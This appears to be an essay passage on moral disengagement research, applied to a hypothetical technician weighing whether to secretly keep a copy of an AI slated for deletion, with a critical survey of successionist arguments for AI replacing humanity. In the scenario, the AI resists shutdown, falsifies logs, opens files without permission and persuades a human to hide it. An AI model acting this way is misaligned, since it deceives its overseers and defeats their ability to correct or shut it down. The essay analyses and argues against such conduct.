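Uncertainty doesn't always make people selfish. *Uncertainty about the impact of social decisions increases prosocial behavior* (Kappes, Nussberger et al., 2018) distinguishes uncertainty about whether a harm will happen from uncertainty about how bad it would be. If you go to work with the flu, you don't know whether you will infect anyone, or whether a person you infect would sneeze for two days or end up in the hospital.

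In their first experiment, 833 people could take 100 cents and leave a stranger 10, or take 85 cents and leave the stranger 85. Some learned that the stranger might be rich, poor or somewhere in between. They chose the equal split about as often as people who knew that the stranger was poor, even though they could have assumed that the stranger was rich and kept the extra money. They also chose it more often than people who knew that the stranger was rich and people who knew nothing about the stranger's income.

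Other participants played a version of the game with the button, in which they didn't know whether the selfish choice would hurt the stranger at all. They were less considerate, as in the earlier studies. The size of that drop is hard to interpret, because Kappes and colleagues counted people as considerate only if they looked and then chose what was better for the stranger.

The technician has both kinds of doubt. She doesn't know whether the copy will ever do anything, which makes it easier to say yes to the AI. She also doesn't know who would get hurt if it did, or how badly, which might make her hesitate. But Kappes and colleagues found no significant effect when the stranger had only a 10% chance of being poor, and the effect appeared only when they spelled the uncertainty out. She may therefore be no more careful if she considers a disaster very unlikely and nobody mentions it.

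Some people who seem to be making excuses may simply dislike not knowing what they are choosing. *The Role of Interpersonal Uncertainty in Prosocial Behavior* (2024) reports that people show familiar patterns, such as favoring themselves, even in decisions that affect nobody else and share only the uncertainty of not knowing how another person would feel.

### Harms that come later

The experiments Bandura cites for his view that remote harm is easier to do concern distance and visibility rather than delay. Economists have a standard way to give later events less weight, called time discounting. If a harm of size H will happen in t years and the discount rate is r per year, its present value is

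H / (1 + r)^t

At 3% a year, a harm 50 years away counts for 1 / 1.03^50, or about 23%, of the same harm today.

Discounting makes sense for money. Someone who owes $1,000 in 50 years can put $228 in an account that pays 3% a year, and it will grow enough to cover the debt. But lives don't earn interest. Suppose a company buries barrels of poison that will leak and kill 100 people in 50 years. Discounting at 3% a year would treat these as 23 deaths today, which is hard to justify when 100 people will die. At the same rate, one death today outweighs 2.6 million deaths in 500 years.

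Better reasons to worry less about distant harms are that somebody may dig up the barrels or find an antidote. But these possibilities make the harm less likely, so a person who has already lowered its probability to account for them shouldn't also discount it for being delayed for the same reason, because that would count the same doubt twice.

People rarely discount at a steady rate. Many would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow, yet would wait the extra day if both payments were a year off. The technician is in a similar position, because the AI will be deleted by morning, while any harm might be years away or might start next week. She could ask what she would want a technician to do if the same message arrived a year from now. If she would want that technician to follow the order, the deletion is probably swaying her because it is so close.

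### One AI and eight billion strangers

The technician knows this AI and has its message in front of her, while the people at risk are everyone else. Psychologists long believed that this kind of contrast has a strong effect, because people seemed to care more about an identified victim than about a statistic. Small and Loewenstein (2003) reported in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* that the effect occurred even when the helper learned nothing about the victim, as long as the victim had already been determined.

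People tend to give more to identified victims than to statistical ones. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) tested whether telling people about this inconsistency changed how much they gave. It made their giving more consistent, but only because they gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones.

These findings have not held up well. FORRT's replication catalog entry *Sympathy and callousness* records one attempt to repeat the 2007 work, in which Maier and colleagues found no identified-victim effect. Other attempts to reproduce the effect have also failed. It would therefore be unwise to explain the technician's sympathy by the fact that the AI has a name and the public doesn't, when a year of working together is enough to explain it.

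Other research also supports the idea that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims tend to receive less help. *Compassion Fade* likewise suggests that the human capacity for sympathy is limited. Pooling studies can't correct for unpublished experiments that found no effect, so help may not shrink as the group grows. But even in a failed replication, people offered about as much for one sick child as for eight.

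People are also less willing to help the same number of victims when more people are in need overall, according to *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*. Saving 100 people feels like a greater achievement when 200 are in need than when a million are. The article describes a theory that people dampen their feelings in advance when they know they will be asked to help several people, so that the scale of the need doesn't overwhelm them. In an experiment it cites, only people who were good at controlling their emotions felt more sympathy for one victim than for eight. If the theory is right, some of this numbness is a way of avoiding distress.

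### A one-in-a-million chance

Suppose that leaving the copy running raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. The number is invented, but the arithmetic is simple:

8,000,000,000 people × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

"Expected" means an average. If a million Earths each took this risk, about one would lose everybody, which is an average of 8,000 deaths per Earth. Someone who knowingly poisoned 8,000 strangers would be one of the worst murderers in history.

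Yet a one-in-a-million risk feels like nothing. On nearly all of those Earths, the technician goes home and never hears of the matter again. None of them loses exactly 8,000 people, so she has no crowd of that size to picture. Each person's risk rises by one in a million, roughly what people accept for a drive of a few hours, though drivers choose to take theirs. Very small probabilities also feel alike. Most of us would feel no difference if the risk were one in a billion, although the expected loss would fall from 8,000 people to eight.

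Many people distrust this kind of calculation, with some reason. The probability is a guess, because nobody has observed a million data centers. If the true probability is one in a thousand, the expected loss is 8 million lives, and if it is one in a trillion, the loss is less than a hundredth of a life. The technician therefore can't learn much about the size of the risk from the calculation. The comparison between AI rule and human misrule had the same weakness.

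The reasoning is also easy to exploit. The AI could tell her that there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will cure every disease, or that its own life is worth more than all human lives combined. If tiny chances of enormous stakes always decide what she does, she has to obey whoever describes the largest stakes. There is also a tiny chance that favors keeping the copy, since engineers might learn from it how to prevent a worse disaster. Before she counts any of these chances, she needs a reason to think that one is more likely than its opposite. She has some evidence here, because the AI has falsified logs and opened files without permission. She can't calculate a probability from that, but it makes harm from this copy more plausible than harm from an ordinary backup.

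Philosophers disagree about whether people must follow expected values. Lara Buchak's work suggests that it may be rational to be averse to risk in a way the standard theory rules out. Snowden (2015) discusses this work and argues that such risk aversion is unjustified when people act for the sake of others. Neither view helps the technician much, because someone who is averse to risk gives more weight to the worst outcome, which here is extinction.

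Someone contributing to a risky project could justify it with a rule that people may ignore any probability of harm below some threshold. Most people follow something like this rule, because daily life would be impossible if they had to avoid every small risk. But small risks add up. If 10,000 people each take a separate one-in-a-million risk with everyone's lives, the total risk is about 1%, even though each person stayed below the threshold.

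So she shouldn't base her decision on the figure of 8,000 alone, or quote it as if someone had measured it. But it does show that she can't dismiss the risk just because the chance is tiny. She also has to consider how many people would bear the risk and what she would gain by taking it.

### Honest doubt or excuse?

People who honestly doubt that something is dangerous usually want to know more, at least when finding out is easy. The technician could call the engineers and ask which files the AI opened and what it was trying to hide. She could also check whether the spare machine can reach the internet. Asking the AI whether it is dangerous doesn't count as checking. If she makes neither check and feels relieved that there isn't time, she is behaving like the people who didn't press the button.

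This is only a clue, because she may be tired, or so used to false alarms that it doesn't occur to her to ask. People can also search hard for evidence and read only what suits them.

One useful check is therefore whether she treats uncertain benefits as strictly as uncertain harms. She dismisses the danger because nobody has proved it, yet she is ready to deceive her employer because the AI might be able to suffer, which nobody has proved either. If a small chance of suffering is enough to act on, a small chance of serious harm to people deserves the same attention. Likewise, if she ignores harm the copy might do in 50 years, she can't count the diseases it might cure by then.

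She may have good grounds for treating the two differently. Perhaps she has read a careful argument that this kind of AI can feel pain, but found no equally careful argument about the danger when she looked for one. The uneven treatment is suspicious when she can't explain it, or when she finds an explanation only after someone points out the difference.

Exley's comparison suggests another check, which is to see how the technician handles doubt when she has no preferred answer. Smoke detectors in a data center sometimes give false alarms, but when one goes off, she presumably goes to look without waiting for proof of a fire. If she wouldn't ignore the alarm because "it's probably nothing," she should ask why she accepts that reason for ignoring an AI that has been falsifying its logs.

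Suppose she does look, and finds that the spare machine has no network connection and that nobody can attach one without a key she doesn't have. Her doubt about the harm is then honest and fairly well founded, but she would still have to put a false name on the job.

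## Dehumanization, blame and the claim that humanity should be replaced

The technician could accept that the copy may hurt people and still feel no guilt if she thinks they matter little (dehumanization) or brought the harm on themselves (attribution of blame). Some writers on AI openly defend a similar-sounding view called successionism, which holds that machines may or should take humanity's place. People can use its language to excuse harm, but that doesn't make the view itself an excuse.

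### The 1975 shock experiment

Bandura thinks it is hard to mistreat people we see as fellow humans, because we feel some of their pain. He retells a story from the writer Primo Levi about a Nazi camp commandant who was asked why the guards degraded prisoners they were going to kill anyway. The commandant said that degrading them made the work less distressing for the men who operated the gas chambers.

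Bandura, Underwood and Fromson tested the idea in an experiment published in 1975. Participants supervised a group of problem solvers and punished poor performance with electric shocks, choosing the strength themselves. The shocks were not real. Before starting, the participants overheard the researchers talking about the group over a microphone that seemed to have been left on by accident. Some heard that the group was perceptive and understanding, some heard that it was "an animalistic, rotten bunch", and the rest heard nothing about its character. Webber (2014) gives some of the wording in *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing*. Some participants set the punishment alone, while others shared responsibility for it.

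Participants gave stronger shocks to the "animalistic" group than to the humanized one, and the shocks were especially severe when participants also shared responsibility. In their comments, participants who were personally responsible for punishing humanized people rarely made excuses, and all of them disapproved of the punishment. Those who shared responsibility for punishing the "animalistic" group often defended it.

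The researchers also varied how often the shocks improved performance. Even when shocks reliably worked, supervisors were reluctant to use them on people they had heard described as human. When shocks usually failed, supervisors sharply increased them for the dehumanized group. Bandura thinks the supervisors took the failure as further proof that these people were at fault. If so, dehumanization had also led them to blame the victims.

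As Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, the label is flawed because "rotten" is an insult that can describe a human. The participants may have given stronger shocks because they disliked the group, without thinking of its members as less than human.

### Contempt or indifference

Someone who wants revenge needs a victim who can feel pain and understand the reason for it. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, therefore predicted that denying people a mind would make it easier to harm them for gain, but not as punishment. They tested this in five online experiments with 1,365 Americans.

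In one experiment, 363 people imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some would receive $2 million for it, while others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. They read either about "a man", with no further details, or about John, who was ambitious and imaginative but also insecure. People were more willing to hurt "a man" than John for money (4.64 against 3.90 on a seven-point scale), but about equally willing to hurt either as punishment (4.04 against 4.13). The difference between these two effects was not quite statistically significant, so this experiment is weak evidence by itself.

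The other studies support the same conclusion. In a survey about drone strikes, people who attributed less of a mind to Iraqi civilians were more willing to approve strikes that killed them, but attributing less of a mind to terrorists was unrelated to approval of killing terrorists. In another experiment, people who imagined pricking a sleeping sadist's finger as punishment attributed more of a mind to him than people who didn't imagine hurting him.

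Rai and colleagues conclude that dehumanization makes people indifferent to suffering rather than eager to cause it. By their account, comparing Jews to rats may have reduced the German public's sympathy more than it fueled Nazi officials' hatred. However, their participants only imagined doing harm, and most people have never had to decide how much money they would accept to injure a stranger's thumb.

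The psychologist Harriet Over doubts that dehumanization explains much. In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2019), she observes that the same Nazi text could call Jews parasites and worms, and also swindlers and thieves, which only humans can be. And people don't necessarily harm what they consider less than human. They love their dogs, for example. In her view, propagandists use animal names because one word can make a group seem disgusting, dangerous and low in status at once, so the audience learns to hate the group while still seeing its members as human.

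Researchers whose work she criticized disagreed. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, called her target a "straw man" and accused her of ignoring much of the evidence. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, thought she raised some good questions but mostly attacked an exaggerated version of the theory. In her reply, *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over (2020) complained that the theory had become hard to refute. She said its defenders now held that people sometimes dehumanize their enemies, sometimes their friends and sometimes even themselves, and that harm only sometimes follows. She asked them to specify what would prove them wrong.

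Landry and colleagues have since tested whether dehumanization is the same as dislike. They combined 120 studies with 128,022 people and found that dehumanizing a group correlated with support for violence against it at 0.35, compared with 0.16 for disliking it. When they analyzed both together, dehumanization still predicted support for violence, but dislike no longer did. Most of those studies had measured dislike only as cold feelings, so the researchers also measured hatred, contempt and disgust in a survey of 3,773 people, most of them from groups in conflict, including Russians and Ukrainians, and Israelis and Palestinians. Dehumanization still predicted support for violence in every sample.

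They also asked 1,180 people who had rated a group as well below fully human whether they meant it. Of these, 59% said they did and 41% said they were expressing something else, so Over is right about a large minority.

I think much of the dispute comes from using "dehumanization" for two different attitudes, as Landry and colleagues suggest. Rai's team measured whether people credit a victim with thoughts and feelings. Landry's team measured whether people rank a group below humanity, which they can do while knowing that its members think and suffer. Ranking a group this way seems to go with support for violence, even violence that people consider righteous. But people who support violence don't necessarily commit it, and all these studies are about one group of humans looking down on another, not about someone who looks down on the whole species, including her own family.

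### Mind children and worthy successors

Many successionists talk about humanity with affection. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In a later book, *Robot*, he described them as humanity's best hope for a long-term future and thought that people should give them every advantage, then "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He saw this as the way children replace their parents in any family, except that these children would be machines.

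Richard Sutton, who likened AI systems to growing children, takes a similar view. In 2023 he told an audience in Shanghai that people should "prepare for, but not fear" the succession from humanity to AI. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that people have some choice about whether to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

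Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who writes about the future of intelligence, wants humanity to give way only to a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future of life in our place. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. An AI that merely defeated us would not qualify. Faggella favors international coordination because he doubts that companies racing each other would build a worthy successor.

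Others argue that preferring humans is a prejudice. The physicist Max Tegmark, in his book *Life 3.0*, recalls a party at which Google co-founder Larry Page defended digital life against Elon Musk's worries and accused him of being "speciesist". The word comes from the animal rights movement, and Page extended the movement's argument to minds made of silicon. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in the 1970s by arguing that ignoring an animal's pain because of its species resembles ignoring a person's pain because of their race.

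The image of humanity as a "bootloader" comes from Musk, who wrote on Twitter in August 2014, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and added that this looked increasingly probable. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Musk was expressing a fear, but without the word "hope", the same image can suggest that people have a single function and become useless once they have performed it. That is close to what the psychologist Nick Haslam calls mechanistic dehumanization, which likens people to machines rather than animals.

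### How many people want this?

Evidence of successionists comes more from essays and social events than from statistics. In June 2025, WIRED reported on a symposium that Faggella held in a San Francisco mansion, where roughly 100 guests, including AI researchers and philosophers, discussed what should come after humanity. Attendance is a poor measure of belief because people also go to such events out of curiosity or to argue.

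In 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Critch estimated roughly, from memory, that more than 5% of the AI professionals with whom he had discussed extinction had argued that human extinction from AI would be morally acceptable, and about another 5% that it would be good. Because he studies extinction risk, he probably hears unusual opinions about it.

Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of the public, or of AI engineers, whether AI should replace humanity. Polls about AI in government are a poor substitute, because a person may want an AI to set the budget and still want humanity to continue.

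### Are humans worth little?

Successionist arguments can combine the claims that humans are worth little, that AIs may be worth as much as humans or more, and that humans deserve to be replaced because of what they have done. Someone can believe any one of these claims and reject the others.

The claim that humans are worth little fits the mechanism of dehumanization. People who make it often point out that machines will be far more intelligent than we are, but we don't normally think intelligence decides whose life counts. A professor's life isn't worth more than a toddler's, and people would object if a hospital gave more intelligent patients better beds.

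A successionist can answer that the gap between people and a superintelligence will be much larger, more like the gap between people and ants. But we know that people feel pain, while we aren't sure that ants feel anything, and building a much smarter machine won't make a person's broken leg hurt any less.

A person can have a low opinion of human life without dehumanizing anyone. Some pessimists think that most lives contain more misery than joy and that it would be better if fewer people were born. They may be wrong, but they reached this view by taking human suffering seriously. The warning sign is that someone has stopped thinking about the suffering at all. Talking about "humanity" makes this easier, because people can use the word without picturing anyone in particular being hurt.

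### Might an AI be worth as much as a person?

The claim that AIs may matter as much as people is not one of Bandura's mechanisms, because it extends moral concern to AIs and someone can accept it without caring less about humans. People have wrongly excluded others from moral concern many times, so the claim is worth considering.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows whether any AI is conscious. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what consciousness requires and have no agreed test for it. Asking an AI doesn't settle the question, because chatbots learn from billions of sentences in which humans describe their feelings and could produce similar ones without feeling anything.

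Uncertainty about whether AI systems are conscious is a good reason to avoid cruelty to them when doing so is easy, but a much weaker reason to let them replace us. If they replaced us and were not conscious, the world would contain impressive machines and nobody to enjoy them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares this future to "a Disneyland without children". By Faggella's own standard, we could not call an AI a worthy successor until we knew that it was conscious.

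Suppose we did know, and each AI could be much happier than any human. A successionist who wants as much happiness as possible could then argue that every resource we use would do more good if an AI had it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom compare giving such minds everything with giving them 99.99% and leaving humans 0.01%. In a rich enough future, that 0.01% could support people very comfortably, and total happiness would be almost as great as if AIs had everything. So the argument from AI happiness supports making room for AIs but gives hardly any reason to get rid of people.

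Consent also matters. A happier family that would enjoy your house more than you do still has no right to move in and throw you out, even though their happiness counts as much as yours. Likewise, AIs would have no right to take humanity's place without its consent, even if each AI is worth as much as a person. Most of the eight billion people who would lose control of their future have never heard of successionism, let alone agreed to it.

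Moravec might reply that no generation asks its grandparents for permission to replace them. That's true, but the grandparents were going to die anyway, and their grandchildren don't usually force them out. A successionist could also propose a slow change, perhaps over centuries, that people freely agreed to. The objection from consent would then be much weaker, and so would the comparison with a technician who hides a copy from her employer.

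### Do humans deserve it?

The claim that humans deserve to be replaced fits the mechanism Bandura calls attribution of blame, in which people see themselves as blameless and provoked into doing harm. Most conflicts are a long series of actions and reactions, so people can pick one of the other side's defensive acts and say the conflict began there. Bandura thinks blaming victims can be worse for them than open cruelty, because onlookers start to look down on people who seem partly responsible for their own suffering, and the victims may eventually believe they are to blame.

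The accusations against humanity are often accurate, but humanity is not a single culprit that wiped out species and built factory farms. About two billion people are under 15. Many adults have had almost no influence over how their country treats animals, and some have spent their lives trying to change it. Punishing all of them equally is collective punishment, which most of us reject when an army burns a village because of one sniper.

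Replacing humanity also wouldn't compensate the victims. It might spare future animals if the AI treated them better than we do, but that is a prediction about the AI and has nothing to do with what humans deserve.

The claim that humans are worthless is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they are guilty. People deserve punishment only if they can understand what they did and could have chosen otherwise, and it is hard to call a being with those abilities worthless. Somebody who calls people vermin when you mention their suffering, and criminals when you mention their rights, is probably choosing whichever description helps their argument at the moment.

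The two attitudes may also lead people to help for different reasons, if the findings of Rai and colleagues extend this far. Someone who sees people as worth little might help an AI for money or convenience without thinking much about the result, while someone who sees them as guilty might help for nothing and want them to know why they were being harmed. Nobody has tested this with AI, and findings about harm as minor as a pinprick may not apply to the fate of a species.

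### Humanlike machines and ordinary people

Spending time with humanlike machines might lower people's regard for other humans. Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill tested this in five studies, reported in *AI-induced dehumanization*. When an AI or a robot seemed to have social and emotional abilities, people attributed more of a mind to it. They then judged people, particularly employees, to be somewhat less human, and became more willing to accept treating them badly. Kim and McGill propose that people start to put humans and machines in the same category, so their opinion of humans moves down toward their opinion of machines.

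This effect weakened when the machine seemed clever but unemotional. When it had abilities that no human could have, people contrasted it with humans instead of grouping the two together. So a friendly assistant may be a greater risk here than an alien superintelligence. But the studies covered only brief impressions and the treatment of workers and customers. They didn't examine the effects of a year of daily contact or views on whether humanity should survive.

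We also find it harder to destroy things that seem human. In Webber's experiments, participants decided whether to kill insects, or how many to kill. They were generally more willing to kill, and felt less guilty, when the insects had not been given human qualities, although the results were not fully consistent across studies. The technician's AI writes to her in plain English and remembers last week's jokes, so deleting it will feel worse than deleting a spreadsheet, whether or not it can suffer.

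Bandura adds that people find it easier to depersonalize strangers than acquaintances, and the technician's acquaintance is the machine.

### What the technician believes

When the technician says that something is about to die and may be able to suffer, she is claiming that an AI might matter as much as a person. This could be true, and it involves no contempt for anyone. But when she calls people "a greedy, violent species" whose replacement would be "no great loss", she accuses them and then treats the accusation as if it settled what they are worth.

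She could try the thought again with particular people, such as the night cleaner and his daughter, who starts school in the autumn. Would it be no great loss if something better replaced them? If she can say this about "the species" but not about them, she doesn't really believe that people are worth little, and was able to say so only because the general word kept her from thinking about individual people.

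When she says "they tried to kill it the first time it disobeyed", she starts the story with the engineers' order. A fuller version would start with the AI opening files without permission and hiding what it had done. She may also want to ask whether the company had treated the AI badly before that, which is a fair question for an investigation. But even if it had, that wouldn't make the cleaner's daughter responsible for anything.

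The remaining possibility is that the AI matters as much as a person. If a human colleague had falsified logs and opened private files, nobody would have the right to kill him. His employer could still take away his keys during an investigation, and she wouldn't hide him in a back room under a false name just because he asked. If the AI is his equal, she has a strong reason to object openly to its deletion, but no reason to let it keep running in secret.

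## Telling moral disengagement from sincere conviction

Alvin York entered the First World War as a conscientious objector. He later came to think that God sometimes permits fighting, and he won the Medal of Honor. Bandura treats York's change of mind as moral justification, which means that York got around a standard he still held. But York may simply have revised the standard, or decided that another one mattered more. He would have fought the same way in each case.

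The same problem arises if the technician leaves the copy running because it may be able to suffer. She may have rationalized breaking her own rule against deceiving people, or she may be acting on a conviction that she ranks above that rule.

### Choosing between principles

Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, argue that most of the people Bandura describes never disengaged from their moral principles. People hold many principles, and sometimes they have to break one to keep another. Someone who lies to save a life still cares about honesty and may feel bad about the lie. In Dahl's research on dilemmas, people who approved of sacrificing one person to save five were often still torn about it.

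Dahl and Waltzer also object to how researchers detect disengagement. A common questionnaire counts agreement with "It is alright to fight to protect your friends" as a sign of it. One study counted the belief that military force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes, which many people would give as their reason for supporting the D-Day landings. Bandura accused a German minister of lending moral legitimacy to a harmful practice because she welcomed a rise in births, which he thinks contributes to overpopulation. In such cases, the diagnosis depends on the researcher's opinion of what is right.

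This objection is serious because people can't disengage from a standard they don't hold. Bandura replied that theories of moral reasoning are incomplete, since the researchers behind them rarely measured what people did. That may be true, but it doesn't help distinguish a disengaged person from a sincere one.

Dahl and Waltzer's own evidence has a similar weakness. They interviewed college students who all remembered cheating, and nearly all of them said that cheating is generally wrong. About half said they hadn't thought they were doing anything wrong at the time. The researchers take this as honest confusion about the rules, but a student who had justified the cheating to himself would say the same thing.

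### Loyal followers

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think people do harm because they believe in a cause and identify with whoever leads it. They call this engaged followership. Bandura thinks Milgram's participants passed responsibility to the experimenter, whereas Haslam and Reicher think they wanted to help science.

Some of their best evidence comes from the experimenter's scripted prompts. In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney point out that participants were most willing to continue when he said the experiment required it, and usually refused when he told them they had no choice. He told them they had no choice only after milder prompts had failed, so the people who heard this were already the most reluctant. But the appeal to the experiment also worked best when Haslam and colleagues compared the prompts in their own controlled experiment.

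They find the same pattern in history. Adolf Eichmann, who organized the transport of Jews to the death camps, challenged his superior Heinrich Himmler when Himmler wavered over deporting the Jews of Hungary. An official who cared only about obeying would have waited for instructions, so the episode doesn't fit the common description of Eichmann as a bureaucrat who followed orders.

One of Milgram's participants later told him, "I am happy to have been of service." Haslam, Reicher and colleagues, in *'Happy to have been of service'*, think this happiness needs explaining more than any lack of distress does. But according to *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, Milgram had by then praised the participants for their contribution to science, so they may have learned from him, after the experiment, to justify what they did as a service to science.

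Other evidence counts against engaged followership. Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012), in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, linked obedience to how strongly each version of Milgram's experiment encouraged people to identify with the experimenter. However, the ratings of identification came from psychologists and first-year students, not from the men who had taken part. Le and Caspar (2026), in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, ordered participants to give another person real, mildly painful shocks, then asked how much they identified with the experimenter. Those who identified more disobeyed about as often as the rest. Several earlier studies had also found no link between identification and obedience.

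Recordings of Milgram's sessions also raise doubts about whether obedient participants acted out of devotion to science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recordings. Participants who went to the maximum voltage broke the rules of the supposed memory test in 48.4% of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6% for those who eventually refused. They often read out the next question while the learner was screaming, so he couldn't have heard it. Someone devoted to science should have wanted to do the test properly. However, part of the gap may come from the later, more stressful stages, which only the obedient participants completed, and the recordings don't reveal anyone's motives.

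In interviews after Milgram's experiment, relatively few participants mentioned a commitment to science. Many said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. Haslam and Reicher, in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, reply that this is compatible with engaged followership. The participants' trust also suggests that some of them had nothing to disengage from, because they didn't think they were hurting anyone. According to Gina Perry, a historian of the experiments quoted in PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), participants who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. But people can also believe that nobody is getting hurt because it suits them to believe it.

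If engaged followership extends to AI, an AI would get more help from the technician by inviting her to share a purpose than by giving her orders. She would then want credit for what she did rather than someone to blame for it.

### Harm as a duty

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai go further and argue that most violence is morally motivated. In Quartz's *Most violence in the world is motivated by personal morality*, Rai describes how they analyzed records of war, torture, genocide and homicide and concluded that the perpetrators mostly felt they were doing right. A father who beats his son to teach him respect doesn't have to excuse the beating to himself, because he thinks he would be a worse father if he didn't do it.

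Fiske and Rai's view contradicts Bandura, who assumes that people have to get past their self-sanctions before they can do serious harm. They think a person may condemn himself for failing to do the harm. Their view fits Rai's finding that people could want a victim punished without denying that he had a mind.

It also makes distress harder to interpret. In his essay *How Could They?*, Rai points out that most people think it right to jump into icy water to save someone who is drowning, though nobody enjoys it. So if the technician's hands shake while she sets up the backup job, that doesn't show she thinks the job is wrong.

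One problem is that much of the evidence about perpetrators' motives comes from the perpetrators, who would like others to think well of them. Fiske and Rai (2014) don't claim that morality is the only motive. In *The prevailing wisdom*, they write that where violence is rare and restricted, a person may need both stronger motives for a killing and weaker motives against it. Moral disengagement could weaken the motives against it, in which case both theories would be right about the same act.

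### Excuses before and after the act

Three decades before Bandura set out his theory, the sociologists Sykes and Matza (1957) described something very similar in juvenile delinquents. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, they argued that delinquents do not live by a code of their own in which crime is right. They reasoned that a boy who believed in such a code would feel indignant when caught, or see himself as a martyr, as early Christians and conscientious objectors did. Instead, many delinquents seemed ashamed. They also admired honest people and followed rules such as not stealing from friends.

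Sykes and Matza concluded that delinquents accept society's rules but make exceptions for themselves. A delinquent says that he couldn't help it, that nobody really got hurt, that the victim deserved it, that his accusers are worse, or that he did it for his friends. All of these resemble Bandura's eight mechanisms except the attack on the accusers, which has no exact counterpart. A sympathizer could easily use it by saying, "These companies only care about money, so who are they to lecture me about safety?"

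Sykes and Matza differ from Bandura mainly in emphasis. They stress that the excuses are often too weak to prevent guilt, and that a boy who breaks the law for a friend may believe in both the law and the friendship. The second point is close to Dahl and Waltzer's view. But Sykes and Matza's evidence was thin, and they admitted that much of it consisted of the impressions of people who worked with delinquents. Also, a teenager who depends on his parents isn't much like an adult with an ideology.

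They also insisted that excuses come before the act and make it possible, and Bandura agrees. Other psychologists, such as Jonathan Haidt, think people usually decide first and reason afterwards, mainly to justify themselves. If so, the excuse doesn't explain why someone acted, only why they feel fine the next day.

Giner-Sorolla, Leidner and Castano (2011) describe people reducing their moral doubts about violence both before and after the fact. Someone who invents an excuse after one act can use it again before the next. The guard who strapped prisoners into the gas chamber may have found his reason after the first execution and relied on it for the other 125.

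### What an investigator should expect to find

The accounts predict different behavior. The original writings are mostly about guilt and timing, so the entries on secrecy and new evidence are largely inferences from the theories.

| Account | Guilt | When the reason appears | Secrecy | Response to new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral disengagement (Bandura) | Little, as long as the excuse holds | Before or during the act | Avoids people who might challenge the excuse | Gives up one excuse and finds another |
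| Competing principles (Dahl and Waltzer) | Regret about the principle they broke | Before | Hides only what the plan requires | Reconsiders if the facts change the balance |
| Engaged followership (Haslam and Reicher) | Strain during the act, pride afterwards | Before, as commitment to a cause | Open with the leader and fellow followers | Stops if the leader or cause loses credibility |
| Virtuous violence (Fiske and Rai) | Perhaps distress, but no sense of having done wrong | Before | Open with people who share the same morality | Stops on learning that the victim did nothing to deserve it |
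| Neutralization (Sykes and Matza) | Often shame, especially when caught | Before | Hides the act, knowing it breaks a valid rule | Keeps the rule and defends the exception |
| Rationalization after the act | Possible until a reason turns up | After | Hides how the decision was really made | Changes the reason but not the conduct |

Secrecy is a more useful sign of moral disengagement when someone hides an act from people who could neither punish nor stop them, such as a friend who would only ask awkward questions. Secrecy in general is weak evidence, since people who hide refugees also keep quiet about it. A lack of guilt is weak evidence too, because a person with a successful excuse and a person with a clear conscience both feel fine.

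### Is successionism a comfort to people who build AI?

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit attributes the spread of successionism to the comfort it gives. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe but keep building it, which is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to see themselves as the hero. Kulveit adds other sources of discomfort, including sadness about becoming obsolete and fear of ending up on the wrong side of history.

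People can relieve this discomfort by deciding that the risk is low, or that it is better for the good guys to get there first. They can also adopt successionism, the view that AI *should* replace humanity, and so see the danger as an achievement. Kulveit thinks this view provides "moral cover" for what people would otherwise recognize as evil. In Bandura's terms, it would be a moral justification that a whole profession can share.

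The AI researcher Richard Ngo called it bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments. He wanted Kulveit to separate the general theory of how ideas spread, the case against successionism, and the explanation of why people believe it. He also thought someone could write much the same essay about AI safety.

That essay is easy to imagine. Someone who works for an AI safety group also gets to be a hero on the right side of history, and might lose their job and sense of purpose if the danger turned out to be small. So even a gloomy belief can be flattering. The parallel isn't perfect, since Kulveit thinks people are also looking for a story in which the future will be good, and fear of AI doesn't offer much of that.

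Kulveit conceded part of this. He said he had similar concerns about the spread of pessimism about AI and had notes for an essay on it. He had used a single case because readers often miss the point of an abstract explanation, but he accepted that several examples would have been better. Some readers thought successionists might simply have found good arguments. He answered that questions about ultimate value are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, so they are likely to choose reasons that suit what they already believe.

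That answer applies to everyone who argues about the long-term future, including Kulveit, so it is a reason to distrust easy certainty on this subject, but not to distrust successionists in particular.

Another reader questioned whether the discomfort exists. Perhaps successionists assume that progress is good and never feel afraid. If so, they have no guilt to relieve, and moral disengagement doesn't explain their view.

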